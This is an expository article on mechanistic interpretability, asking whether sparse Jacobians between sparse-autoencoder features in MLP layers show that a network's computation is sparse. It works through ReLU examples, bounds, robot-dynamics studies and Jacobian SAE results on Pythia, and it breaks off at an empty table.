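# Whether Locally Sparse Jacobians Show That a Neural Network's Computation Is Sparse

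## What a sparse Jacobian is and why it is used

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to describe, in terms people can understand, how a trained neural network turns inputs into outputs. Much of this work relies on derivatives, which measure how fast each output of some part of the network changes as each input changes. The matrix of these derivatives is called the Jacobian, and it is sparse when only a few of its entries are far from zero. Some researchers take a sparse Jacobian as evidence that the computation itself is sparse, meaning that each output depends on only a few inputs. But a Jacobian is computed at one set of input values, so it may not show how the network behaves at others.

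### The MLP layer

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers for each one. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream, and each layer adds its output to it. Attention layers carry information from one token's vector to another's. MLP layers (for multilayer perceptron) work on each token's vector separately. In the simplest design, an MLP layer takes a vector $x$ and computes

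$$z = W_1 x + b_1, \qquad y = W_2\,\phi(z) + b_2.$$

The matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$ hold the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Each entry of $z$ belongs to one neuron, which multiplies every entry of $x$ by its own weight, adds up the results and adds a constant from $b_1$. The activation function $\phi$ then acts on each neuron's total. The easiest activation function to reason about is ReLU, which leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Pythia, a family of small open language models used in much of this research, uses a smoothed version called GELU. $W_2$ then combines the neurons' outputs into the layer's output $y$.

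If $\phi$ were the identity function, the layer would reduce to the single matrix $W_2 W_1$ (plus a constant), and its connections would be the entries of that matrix, the same for every input. The activation function makes the connections depend on the input.

### Features, and the dictionaries that estimate them

The usual objection to describing such a layer neuron by neuron is that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated concepts. A common explanation is superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a direction in the layer's activations, and its activation measures how strongly that direction is present on a given input. When features outnumber dimensions, some directions must overlap, so the features cannot each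 have their own neuron.

To estimate the directions, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites an activation vector as a weighted sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

$$s = \sigma(W^{\text{enc}} x + b^{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W^{\text{dec}} s + b^{\text{dec}}.$$

The encoder gives every feature a score, the selection rule $\sigma$ sets most of the scores to zero, and the decoder sums the directions of the remaining features. The TopK rule, described in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), keeps only the k largest scores, so whoever trains the SAE chooses the number of active features directly. The public Pythia-70M SAEs examined in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) keep 16 of 32,768 features at each token.

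These features are estimates, and Shi and colleagues point out that the network need not use a feature just because it fits a description in words. Some researchers also still find neurons useful as units of analysis. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of components that accounts for how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects. About 200 MLP neurons accounted for this behavior almost perfectly, which made neurons comparable to SAE features. The argument about Jacobians is the same whichever units one uses.

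A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it learns to predict an MLP layer's output from that layer's input instead of reconstructing its own input. It does this through a much wider hidden layer in which few features are active at once. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) uses a transcoder as an interpretable replacement for the MLP. A researcher who instead trains one SAE on the MLP's input and another on its output still has to find out how the original layer turns the input features into the output features.

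### Why few connections are worth having

Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, explain the appeal of sparse connections with a comparison to Python functions. A reader can understand a function that takes 5 arguments, but one that takes 32,000, roughly the size of a typical SAE dictionary, is nearly impossible to reason about, even if every argument has a clear name.

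An ordinary SAE limits how many features are active on a token, but each active output feature may still depend a little on every active input feature. Farnik and colleagues therefore trained pairs of SAEs with an added penalty on the Jacobian between them. This produced much sparser Jacobians than ordinary SAEs give, with slightly worse reconstruction.

### A Jacobian worked by hand

The Jacobian of a function at a given input is the matrix $J$ with entries

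$$J_{ij} = \frac{\partial y_i}{\partial x_j},$$

the rate at which output $i$ changes per unit of change in input $j$ while the other inputs stay fixed. Each row belongs to an output and each column to an input. Take a layer with two inputs, two ReLU neurons and two outputs:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(2x_1), \quad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 3), \quad y_1 = h_1 + 2h_2, \quad y_2 = h_2 - h_1.$$

At the input $(1, 1)$ the two neurons' totals are 2 and −1, so neuron 1 is on and neuron 2 is off. A small nudge to either input changes neither fact. Close to this input, then, the layer is simply $y_1 = 2x_1$ and $y_2 = -2x_1$. At the input $(1, 4)$ both totals equal 2, both neurons are on, and the layer is $y_1 = 4x_1 + 2x_2 - 6$ and $y_2 = -x_1 + x_2 - 3$. The two Jacobians are

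$$J_{(1,1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ -2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{(1,4)} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 2 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

At $(1, 1)$ the column for $x_2$ is all zeros, as if that input were disconnected. At $(1, 4)$ every entry is nonzero, even though the weights are the same. In general the Jacobian of an MLP layer is $W_2 D W_1$, where $D$ is a diagonal matrix of the activation function's slopes, one per neuron. For ReLU the slope is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off, so the input affects the Jacobian only through which neurons are on.

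The calculation between two SAEs adds a step at each end. Farnik and colleagues start from the active input features, decode them into an activation vector, run the MLP, and encode the result into output features. By the chain rule,

$$J = W_y^{\text{enc}}\, W_2\, D\, W_1\, W_x^{\text{dec}},$$

with the encoder's rows and the decoder's columns cut down to the active features. With 32,000 features on each side the complete matrix has about a billion entries for every token, but TopK allows only k × k of them to differ from zero, which makes 1,024 when k is 32. All the other zeros come free with the selection rule, before anyone has learned anything about the MLP. A claim of computational sparsity has to rest on the entries inside that small block.

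### Linearization and attribution

To linearize a function at a point is to replace it with the straight line, or flat plane, that has the same value and slope there. The predicted effect of a change in an input is then the derivative times the change. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write this for an activation $a$ that moves by $\delta$ and a score $M$ that the model computes from it:

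$$\hat{\Delta} = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta, \qquad E = \Delta - \hat{\Delta}.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the actual change, and $E$ is the linearization error. In the small layer above, starting from $(1, 1)$, the linear approximation says that raising $x_1$ by 0.5 raises $y_1$ by $2 \times 0.5 = 1$. The actual change is also 1, from 2 to 3. The error is zero because raising $x_1$ didn't switch any neuron on or off.

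An attribution multiplies a derivative by the activation of the input feature itself:

$$\text{attribution of input } j \text{ to output } i = x_j \, J_{ij}.$$

The product is a linear estimate of how much the output would fall if someone set the input to zero. Setting a component to zero and running the network again is called zero ablation. Other versions of the test replace the component with its average value or with its value on a contrasting prompt, and researchers call the latter activation patching. At the input $(1, 4)$, the attribution of $x_2$ to $y_1$ is $4 \times 2 = 8$, but setting $x_2$ to zero lowers $y_1$ from 6 to 2, a fall of 4. The attribution is twice as large as the actual fall because neuron 2 switches off once $x_2$ drops to 2, and lowering $x_2$ further has no effect on $y_1$.

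The larger diagrams in this field are built from attributions. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses attribution graphs to trace a model's work on a single prompt. The weight of an edge in these graphs is the source feature's activation times a derivative, taken with the nonlinear parts of the model held fixed. The paper compares the simplified model behind such a graph to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function near one point and becomes less accurate farther from it.

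### Why not simply run the test?

Researchers prefer derivatives mostly because they take less computation, even though attribution only estimates the effect that ablation measures exactly. Each ablation measures the effect of one component on one prompt and needs its own run of the network. The largest models can have billions of components, according to *AtP* (2024), a paper on making attribution estimates faster and more reliable. A single backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients during training, gives the derivative of one output number with respect to every activation in the network. According to Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, this pass estimates the effects of all the components on a prompt but misses the curvature.

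Automatic differentiation fills only one row of the Jacobian per backward pass, so it needs k passes for k active output features. Farnik and colleagues avoided this by deriving the formula above by hand, which left three matrix multiplications and a few quick elementwise operations. This made the Jacobian fast enough to compute that they could penalize it throughout training. Training a pair of their SAEs on Pythia-70M took 72 minutes, compared with 33 minutes for one ordinary SAE, so the Jacobian added little to the time needed to train two.

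The saving is much less obvious for a single layer. Li timed 48 interventions that each removed or weakened a feature at one token. Rerunning the model's block for every intervention took 2.93 milliseconds on an Nvidia A100, while a prediction built from derivatives took 10.3 milliseconds. Someone studying one layer with a few dozen active features can therefore test them all directly.

### What a near-zero derivative leaves open

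A near-zero entry in a Jacobian means that a small change to one input feature, with the others held at their current values, barely changes one output feature. A large change may still have an effect. In the small layer, the entry for $x_2$ and $y_1$ is exactly zero at $(1, 1)$, yet raising $x_2$ by 3 takes $y_1$ from 2 to 6. Zero ablation would not reveal this effect either, because setting $x_2$ to zero at $(1, 1)$ leaves $y_1$ unchanged.

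A result on one input also may not hold on others. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of an experiment on one input which shows that a feature for Polish surnames activates a feature after the MLP. On another input, a feature for English surnames might activate the later feature just as well, or the Polish-surname feature might be active while the later feature is not. The experiment cannot rule out either possibility.

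The programming comparison has the same gap. Consider a function that takes 31,999 numbers and a position in the list, and returns the number at that position. On any one call, the derivative is 1 with respect to the chosen number and 0 with respect to every other number. The Jacobian is therefore very sparse on every call, even though the function depends on all 32,000 of its arguments. One Jacobian can't show whether an MLP layer behaves like this or like a function that has only 5 arguments.

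If an output feature does not depend on an input feature, the derivative between them is zero on every input, so a sparse computational graph guarantees a sparse Jacobian. The converse is false. Farnik and colleagues acknowledge that "a sparse Jacobian does not in and of itself imply a sparse computational graph". They defend the inference with evidence that the MLP is close to linear between their SAEs, because the slope of a linear function at one point determines the effect of a change of any size. The strength of this evidence depends on which layers they tested and how far they moved the inputs.

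## Decide which sparsity claim is being tested

Someone who says that a layer computes sparsely may mean any of three things:

- The layer is locally sparse at one input. At that input, only a few entries of the Jacobian are far from zero.
- The layer is locally sparse at every input in some set, though the few entries that matter may differ from one input to the next.
- The layer is sparse over the whole set. One short list of connections, the same for every input, is enough. If the set contains everything the network has to handle, the layer is globally sparse.

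A sparse Jacobian at one input is direct evidence of local sparsity there. Sparse Jacobians at thousands of inputs can support the claim that the layer is locally sparse at every input. Neither result shows that each output depends on a fixed short list of input variables.

The difference is easy to state with sets. Let $S(x)$ be the set of pairs (output feature $i$, input feature $j$) whose Jacobian entry at the input $x$ is larger in size than some threshold. For a set of inputs $\mathcal{X}$, compare

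$$\max_{x \in \mathcal{X}} |S(x)| \quad \text{with} \quad \Big|\bigcup_{x \in \mathcal{X}} S(x)\Big|.$$

The first number is the most connections that any single input uses. The second is the number of connections that at least one input uses. If the second is small, so is the first. But the first can be small while the second is large when the connections used change from input to input, as in the list-lookup function of the previous section.

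Physical systems, too, are often sparse locally but not globally. In a game of billiards, few balls touch at any moment, but over a whole game any ball may hit any other. *Counterfactual Data Augmentation using Locally Factored Dynamics* (Pitis, Creager and Garg, 2020) uses this example to explain why a global graph of influences is seldom sparse. Under the paper's definition, the global graph has an edge between two variables if one affects the other in even a single situation, however unlikely. Most realistic graphs are therefore fully connected or nearly so, and the paper quotes the statistician Andrew Gelman's remark that "there are (almost) no true zeros". A strict claim of global sparsity is thus almost always false, and a useful claim has to specify a threshold, a set of inputs, or both.

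Pitis and colleagues restrict the set of states. Their example is a robot with two arms. The global graph connects everything because the arms can touch, but the graph for states in which the arms are far apart splits into two separate parts. This smaller graph is correct for any change that starts and ends in the restricted set. *Disentangling Dynamical Systems* (2026) similarly states that an edge is missing from a region's graph if and only if the corresponding derivative is zero at every point in the region.

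The distinction between these claims matters in software that computes derivatives. A program given the positions of a Jacobian's zero entries in advance can compute several columns in one pass. If the assumed pattern includes too many nonzero entries, the program only runs more slowly, but if it misses one, the derivatives can be wrong. *Sparser, Better, Faster, Stronger* (Hill and Dalle, 2025) therefore distinguishes a local pattern, which is valid at one input, from a global pattern, which is valid over the whole domain. In one of its examples, ReLU, $\max(z, 0)$ does not depend on $z$ near an input where $z$ is negative, but the global pattern must include $z$ because $z$ is positive at other inputs. *Specification-Aware Sparse Differentiation* (2026), which concerns planning software, describes a method that finds the pattern at one point and reuses it at the next only after a test confirms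 that it still holds. Without such a test, a sparse pattern found at one prompt may not hold at another.

### Where a zero entry comes from

The formula for the Jacobian between two SAEs becomes easier to read if one collects the weights on either side of the slopes:

$$A = W_y^{\text{enc}} W_2, \qquad B = W_1 W_x^{\text{dec}}, \qquad J(x) = A\, D(x)\, B.$$

Written out entry by entry, with $\phi'(z_l)$ for the slope of neuron $l$ at its current total, this is

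$$J_{ij}(x) = \sum_l A_{il}\, \phi'(z_l(x))\, B_{lj}.$$

Each term corresponds to a path from input feature $j$ to output feature $i$ through neuron $l$, where $B_{lj}$ is the weight into the neuron and $A_{il}$ is the weight out of it. Both weights are the same for every input. The input affects the matrix only through the slopes and TopK selection, which determines which rows and columns count.

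This formula shows why two zeros that look alike in the Jacobian can have very different meanings. In one case the product $A_{il}B_{lj}$ is zero for every neuron, so no neuron links the two features and the entry is zero for every possible input. In the other case some neurons do link them, but at this particular $x$ those neurons are flat, or their terms cancel. Suppose two ReLU neurons contribute $+3$ and $-3$ to an entry. While both are on the entry is 0, and as soon as one of them switches off it becomes 3 or −3. The zero was a fact about $x$ only. (Cancellation can be permanent, for instance when two neurons have identical incoming weights and biases and opposite outgoing weights, but nobody should assume it without checking.)

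Second derivatives don't distinguish these cases in a ReLU layer. Near an input $x$ where every linking neuron is off, the output feature's score does not change with the input feature, so all its higher derivatives with respect to that feature are zero too. Derivatives at $x$ therefore can't show whether a neuron would switch on a little farther away. To find that out, one has to examine the weights or change the input.

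In language models, exact zeros of either kind are rare among active features. Trained weights and SAE directions are dense vectors, so products such as $A_{il}B_{lj}$ are seldom exactly zero. GELU's slope approaches zero for very negative totals but is exactly zero at only one total, near −0.75. Farnik and colleagues note that nothing in their method produces exact zeros between active features, so they count entries below a threshold. For such a layer, the useful question is how large the weights allow an entry to become on any input.

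### A bound that holds for every input

Let $L$ be the largest slope, in absolute value, that the activation function has anywhere. The size of a sum is at most the sum of the sizes of its terms, and no slope exceeds $L$, so

$$|J_{ij}(x)| \;\le\; \sum_l |A_{il}|\,|\phi'(z_l(x))|\,|B_{lj}| \;\le\; L \sum_l |A_{il} B_{lj}| \;=\; C_{ij}.$$

The right-hand side does not contain $x$. For ReLU, $L$ is 1. For GELU, the slope at a total $z$ is $P(z) + z\,p(z)$, where $P(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$ and $p(z)$ is its density. The derivative of this expression is $(2 - z^2)\,p(z)$, so the slope is greatest at $z = \sqrt{2}$, where it is about 1.13. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) lists this constant and those of other activation functions, all checked numerically. Using 1 for GELU, as for ReLU, gives a value slightly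 too small to be a bound.

The small layer from the previous section shows how this works. Its features are simply its inputs and outputs, so $A = W_2$ and $B = W_1$:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad B = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad C = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 2 \\ 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

At the input $(1,1)$ the derivative of $y_1$ with respect to $x_2$ was zero, but its bound is 2, and it reaches 2 at $(1,4)$. The bound for the derivative of $y_2$ with respect to $x_1$ is 3, which no input reaches. The path through neuron 1 contributes −2 when that neuron is on, and the path through neuron 2 contributes +1 when that one is on, so the derivative is always between −2 and 1. For ReLU one can always tighten the bound this way, by adding the positive terms and the negative terms separately.

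Changing input feature $j$ by $\delta$, with the others fixed, changes the score of output feature $i$ by at most $C_{ij}|\delta|$, whatever the starting point. If $C_{ij}$ is small, a researcher can therefore rule out the connection without sampling any inputs. A large $C_{ij}$ doesn't show whether the connection is strong or weak, because the linking neurons may never be on together, or their terms may mostly cancel.

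In a wide layer, most of the bounds are likely to be large for this second reason. If 2,000 neurons contribute terms of similar size and random sign, the sum of their absolute values is about $\sqrt{2000} \approx 45$ times the typical size of the signed sum. The input-independent bound takes little computation and is valid for every input, but it is often too loose to show that a layer is sparse. The usual remedy is to compute intervals for the neurons' totals over a limited box of inputs, which can show that some neurons never switch on within that box.

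### When zero derivatives do prove independence

Local measurements can support a claim about a whole range of inputs if they cover the whole range. Suppose each input feature can take any value in its own interval, so that the possible inputs form a box, and the output $f_i$ varies smoothly with the inputs. If $\partial f_i / \partial x_j$ is zero at every point of the box, then $f_i$ does not depend on $x_j$ anywhere in the box.

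The proof is short. Pick two points $a$ and $b$ in the box that differ only in $x_j$. The straight line between them stays inside the box, and along it only $x_j$ changes. By the fundamental theorem of calculus,

$$f_i(b) - f_i(a) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_i}{\partial x_j}\big(a + t(b-a)\big)\,(b_j - a_j)\,dt = 0,$$

because the derivative under the integral is zero everywhere on the line. The points were arbitrary, so changing $x_j$ never changes $f_i$. *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (2024) proves this for functions defined on the whole space, along with the easier converse that an output which ignores $x_j$ has a zero derivative with respect to it everywhere.

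The result also holds for ReLU layers, even though they have kinks where the derivative does not exist. As $x_j$ moves along the line, each neuron's total either stays constant or crosses zero at most once, so the line splits into finitely many pieces on which $f_i$ has constant slope. If every slope is zero, $f_i$ is constant on each piece, and because it is continuous, it is constant along the whole line.

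In practice derivatives are small but not exactly zero, and the same argument gives an approximate result. If the derivative is at most $\varepsilon$ in size throughout the box, a change of $\Delta$ in $x_j$ changes $f_i$ by at most $\varepsilon|\Delta|$. But these errors can add up. Leaving out 1,000 connections, each with a derivative of at most 0.01, can cause an error as large as 10 when all 1,000 inputs change by 1.

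The theorem requires a function without jumps because a function with jumps, such as rounding to the nearest integer, can have a derivative of zero almost everywhere and still depend on its input. Hill and Dalle's global patterns record a zero for rounding. This is right for their purpose of computing derivatives, but it doesn't mean that the output is independent of the input. TopK selection also causes jumps, so the theorem applies to the features' scores before selection and not to the activations after it.

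The shape of the region also matters. Suppose the inputs form a U. The left arm has $x_1$ between 0 and 1, the right arm has $x_1$ between 2 and 3, and a bar below $x_2 = 1$ joins them. Let the output be 0 on the left arm and the bar, and $x_2 - 1$ on the right arm. The derivative with respect to $x_1$ is then zero everywhere on the U. But at $x_2 = 2$ the output is 0 on the left arm and 1 on the right, so it does depend on $x_1$. *Interaction Asymmetry* (2024) gives a U-shaped set as an example that is connected in the ordinary sense but does not meet the stronger condition needed to get from local to global independence. A box has no gap like the one between the arms, but the activations a model produces on real text may well have such gaps. Filling them in means requiring the derivative to be zero at combinations of features that never occur in the model.

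Most researchers have a finite sample of inputs rather than a box or a U. Zero derivatives at the sampled points are not enough, because the weights may allow nonzero derivatives between them. Suppose a single neuron links two features and is on for one input in 1,000. A random sample of 1,000 inputs will miss it with probability $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%, and every derivative in the sample will then be zero. In a ReLU network, the Jacobian at a sampled point stays the same throughout the surrounding region in which no neuron switches on or off. *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh et al., 2021) proves a result of this type for image networks, showing that the sparse pathways it selects by each neuron's contribution to the output are linear within a ball around the input. But a layer with $n$ neurons may have up to $2^n$ on/off patterns,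 so a sample of any practical size leaves most of them unexamined.

### A layer with a hundred switches

A small example shows how sparse every Jacobian can be while nothing is sparse over the whole set of inputs. Take 100 channels. Channel $g$ has a signal $x_g$ between 0 and 1 and a switch $s_g$, which is 1 for on and 0 for off, and exactly one switch is on at a time. The output is

$$y = \sum_{g=1}^{100} \max(0,\; x_g + 2s_g - 2).$$

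Each term is one ReLU neuron. If its switch is on, its total input is $x_g$, which it outputs unchanged. If its switch is off, its total input is $x_g - 2$, which is at most −1, so it outputs zero. The layer therefore outputs the signal of whichever channel is on.

At any input where that signal is above zero, the derivative of $y$ is 1 with respect to the signal, 2 with respect to its switch, and 0 with respect to the other 198 inputs. A researcher who computed the Jacobian at a million such inputs would find 2 nonzero entries out of 200 every time. But which 2 they are depends on the input, and each of the 200 matters for some input. Even a researcher who kept a running list of the nonzero entries would need many inputs to see this, because 100 inputs with channels chosen at random would include only about 63 of the 100 channels.

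Now start from an input where switch $g$ is on with $x_g = 0.5$, and let another channel $h$ have $x_h = 0.8$. The output is 0.5. The derivatives at this input give the following predictions:

| Change to the input | Predicted change in $y$ | Actual change in $y$ |
|---|---|---|
| Turn $s_g$ off | −2 | −0.5 |
| Turn $s_h$ on as well | 0 | +0.8 |
| Turn $s_g$ off and $s_h$ on | −2 | +0.3 |

Turning $s_g$ off lowers the neuron's total from 0.5 to −1.5, but its output stops falling when the total reaches zero, a quarter of the way through the drop. Turning $s_h$ on raises the other neuron's total from −1.2 to 0.8, but its output doesn't change until the total becomes positive. The change in the second row produces an input that doesn't have exactly one switch on, and one might object that the layer never has to handle such an input. The change in the third row keeps exactly one switch on, and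 the prediction still has the wrong sign.

As in the small layer, zero ablation at the original input would not have revealed the problem, because the other switches are already at zero and the other signals are already blocked. The missing connections show up only when someone turns on one of those switches.

The weights do reveal them. In this layer $A$ is a row of 100 ones, and row $g$ of $B$ has a 1 in the column for $x_g$ and a 2 in the column for $s_g$. The bound $C$ is 1 for every signal and 2 for every switch, so it rules out none of the 200 inputs. The bound is also exact here, since the derivative with respect to each input equals its bound whenever that input's channel is on.

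This layer does have a sparse description. Each neuron has only two inputs, so $B$ has 200 nonzero entries out of 20,000. Each of the 100 neurons passes on its own signal if its own switch is on, and the layer adds up the results. That description is short and correct for every allowed input, even though $y$ itself depends on many inputs. A Jacobian between input and output features adds up all the paths through the neurons, so it cannot show this intermediate structure. A claim about sparsity therefore needs to name the units it connects, as well as the inputs it covers. The example doesn't show whether the neurons of a trained language model are as simple as these.

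### Robots whose true dynamics are known

Local and global sparsity can be compared properly only where the true dependencies are available. Pandaram, Hollenstein and colleagues (2025) had access to them in *Dynamic Sparsity*, which studies simulated robots. A physics simulator computes a robot's next state from its current state and action, and because the simulator is differentiable, they could compute its exact Jacobian at every step. For each of eight standard tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart, catching a ball in a cup and making a two-dimensional cheetah run, they trained a controller and collected a million steps from it with some randomness in its actions. They treated a Jacobian entry as zero if its size was below $10^{-12}$.

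Few entries stayed at zero throughout the sample. In four of the eight tasks, every entry of the Jacobian relating one state to the next was nonzero at least once. The cheetah and a walking robot each had 17 of 324 entries that were always zero (about 5%), a swimming robot had 30 of 256 (about 12%), and a reaching arm had 3 of 16 (about 19%). No entry for the effects of actions stayed at zero in any task. These shares are upper limits on the true global sparsity, since an entry that was zero at every sampled step may be nonzero at an unsampled one. The sample also came from trained controllers, which keep to the states that are useful for their task.

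Zeros that depended on the state were much more common, and they had physical causes. When a robotic finger spun an object, the Jacobian was sparser while the object spun freely and denser while the finger touched it. In the ball task, it was sparser while the string was slack. In the cheetah, sparsity varied with the gait. Pandaram and colleagues suggest that contact with the ground or an object explains the changes in five of the eight tasks. Entries usually stayed zero or nonzero for several steps and then flipped. The exception was the reaching arm, where no entry flipped, so a list of connections made at one sampled step would have been correct at all the others.

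They then trained MLPs with two layers of 512 neurons to predict the next state, and checked whether the networks' Jacobians had the same zeros as those of the true dynamics. Training made the Jacobians sparser, but they remained far less sparse than the simulator's. Even when the training loss included the simulator's Jacobian as a target, the gap was still several orders of magnitude. Penalizing all of the network's derivatives made the Jacobian sparser but the predictions worse. Penalizing only the entries that should have been zero made it sparser without harming the predictions, but this requires knowing in advance which entries those are.

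Part of this shortfall probably comes from the counting rule. The networks used ELU, an activation function whose slope at a negative total $z$ is $e^{z}$, and an entry counted as zero only if it was smaller than $10^{-6}$. A single ELU neuron's slope is that small only when its total is below about −14, so a network could have many negligible entries and still score close to zero for sparsity. Even so, the result is a reason not to infer a network's structure from its task's structure, or the reverse, because these networks learned to predict dynamics that often have zeros without developing many zeros of their own.

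### How much do inputs share in trained networks?

Nobody has the true list of dependencies for a trained network, but researchers can check whether the same small parts suffice for different inputs. Khakzar and colleagues review earlier work on image classifiers, which found that pathways of active neurons overlapped heavily for images of the same class and that the very sparse pathways found by pruning differed between classes. This suggests that researchers can learn little about how a network processes pictures of cars from a sparse pathway found on pictures of dogs.

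Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, asked the same question about ten language models with between 7 and 14 billion parameters. For each of several thousand short texts, they looked for a small subgraph of the model that could reproduce its prediction of the next token with everything else set to zero. About 0.1% of the graph was enough to recover the most likely token. They also compared the components (attention heads, MLP layers and residual connections) in the subgraphs for random pairs of texts. About half of the components used for at least one text in a pair were used for both, so two subgraphs of equal size would share about two thirds of their components.

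Kervadec and colleagues describe this core as stable, and the overlap is far greater than chance would produce. But a third of the components still differ between a typical pair of texts, and the number of components used by at least one text can keep growing as more texts are added. Their graph also represents a whole MLP layer acting on one token as a single edge, so two texts that share that edge may use entirely different neurons inside it. The overlap they measured is therefore compatible with either a fixed or a changing set of connections between the layer's features.

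## Measure the Jacobian and test it with large changes

A researcher who wants to show that few connections link a layer's features has to compute the Jacobian on many tokens, then check that its entries predict the effect of changing a feature by a realistic amount. Farnik and colleagues did both for their Jacobian SAEs, on the MLP layers of three Pythia models. Their derivatives agreed with the true changes for nearly 98% of the feature pairs they tested, but most of those pairs barely interact, so the figure is weaker evidence than it looks.

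### Two SAEs and a penalty on the Jacobian

Farnik and colleagues put one SAE on the MLP's input vector $x$ and another on its output vector $y$, and train both at once. Between the two sets of features lies the function

$$f_s = e_y \circ f \circ d_x \circ \tau_k,$$

which one reads from right to left. Here $\tau_k$ is the TopK rule, $d_x$ the input SAE's decoder, $f$ the MLP, and $e_y$ the output SAE's encoder, which has its own TopK rule. The training loss for one token is

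$$\mathcal{L} = \text{MSE}(x, \hat{x}) + \text{MSE}(y, \hat{y}) + \frac{\lambda}{k^2} \sum_{i,j} |J_{ij}|.$$

The MSE terms are the mean squared errors of the two reconstructions. The last term is an L1 penalty, proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the Jacobian's entries. At most $k^2$ entries can be nonzero, so the term equals $\lambda$ times the average absolute value of those $k^2$. With $\lambda = 0$, the loss would train two ordinary SAEs.

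An L1 penalty pushes small and large entries toward zero equally hard, which tends to leave a few large entries and many tiny ones. It also shrinks the large entries. Farnik mentions trying about a dozen alternatives in *[PAPER] Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, a LessWrong post announcing the work. SCAD, a penalty that stops growing once an entry is large, did slightly better, but the paper uses L1 because it is simpler.

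Farnik and colleagues compute only the $k \times k$ block of the Jacobian for the active features, so that they can apply the penalty throughout training. For a batch of 1,000 tokens, with 32,000 features on each side and $k = 32$, this cuts the number of entries from about a trillion to about a million.

The rule $\tau_k$ at the start of $f_s$ makes this shortcut exact. The input SAE has already set all but $k$ activations to zero, so applying TopK again changes the derivatives but not the values. Without $\tau_k$, slightly raising an inactive input feature above zero could change the MLP's output, which would make the derivative nonzero. $\tau_k$ keeps the raised feature off because it still ranks below the $k$ active ones. Farnik and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that a TopK SAE could never produce an input with more than $k$ active features.

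In an early version, the second SAE was trained on the MLP's outputs for the first SAE's reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Those outputs shifted every time the first SAE changed, which made training unstable. Farnik and colleagues fixed this by giving the MLP the true vector $x$ instead.

They trained each pair on 300 million tokens with $k = 32$. The dictionaries had 64 features per activation dimension for Pythia-410M and 32 for the smaller models. With small values of $\lambda$, the SAEs behaved much like ordinary ones. With $\lambda$ above 1, every measure of quality got worse, almost entirely in the output SAE. The best compromise was a $\lambda$ of about 0.5 for Pythia-410M and about 1 for Pythia-70M. At those values, the model predicted text only slightly worse from the SAEs' reconstructions than from those of ordinary SAEs. The features' automated interpretability scores stayed about the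 same.

### The count depends on the threshold

Farnik and colleagues examined 10.24 billion Jacobian entries from 10 million tokens and counted those whose absolute value exceeded a threshold, most often 0.01. At each threshold, the share of entries above it was much smaller than with ordinary SAEs.

The same threshold can give very different pictures of different layers, however. An appendix to the paper lists the average absolute size of the Jacobian entry for each pair of features, taken over the tokens on which both features were active:

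| Layer | Median over pairs | Mean over pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, layer 3 | 0.0087 | 0.0133 |
| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 0.0045 | 0.0072 |
| Pythia-410M, layer 15 | 0.0007 | 0.0019 |

On the Pythia-70M layer, half of the pairs average more than 0.0087, so a threshold of 0.01 would probably count close to half of the block as connections, or several hundred per token. On the Pythia-410M layer, the mean is 0.0019, so at most 19% of the pairs can average more than 0.01. The threshold of $10^{-6}$ that Pandaram and colleagues used for their robot models would count almost every entry in all three layers. These figures weight all pairs equally, whether they occur twice or thousands of times, so they are only a rough guide to a typical token.

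Some Jacobian entries are much larger than average. In Pythia-410M, one input feature and one output feature are both active on the token just before "'t" in contractions such as "didn't" and "couldn't". The derivative between them reaches about 0.4, about 200 times the mean for that layer. A sparse description should contain connections like this one, which a reader can understand without knowing anything about the other 1,023 entries.

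### The comparison with random networks

An analysis method might produce sparse Jacobians from any network, even an untrained one. To check this, Farnik and colleagues replaced the weights of the Pythia models with random values, trained SAEs on the resulting networks and computed the same counts. The concern was reasonable because Heap and colleagues had found that ordinary SAEs get roughly equal interpretability scores on random and trained transformers.

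The Jacobians were substantially sparser in the trained networks than in the random ones, with or without the penalty. The penalty also improved sparsity by a larger factor in the trained networks. With ordinary SAEs, the gap between trained and random networks was fairly small. Farnik and colleagues conclude that training gives an MLP a sparse structure that Jacobian SAEs find but ordinary SAEs mostly fail to align with.

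A commenter on Farnik's post objected that the counts could not support this conclusion. If training only multiplied an MLP's output by a small constant, every entry of the Jacobian would shrink by the same factor. Fewer entries would pass the threshold, so the layer would seem sparser even though it still combined its inputs exactly as before.

The commenter proposed measures that do not change when every entry shrinks together. One is kurtosis, the average fourth power of the entries' deviations from their mean, divided by the square of their variance. It is high when a few entries are far larger than the rest. Another is the ratio of the L1 norm (the sum of the absolute values) to the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares). For a block of 1,024 entries, this ratio is 1 if a single entry is nonzero and 32 if all of them are equally large. Three invented blocks show the difference:

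| Block of 1,024 entries | Entries above 0.01 | L1 norm ÷ L2 norm | Entries above a tenth of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
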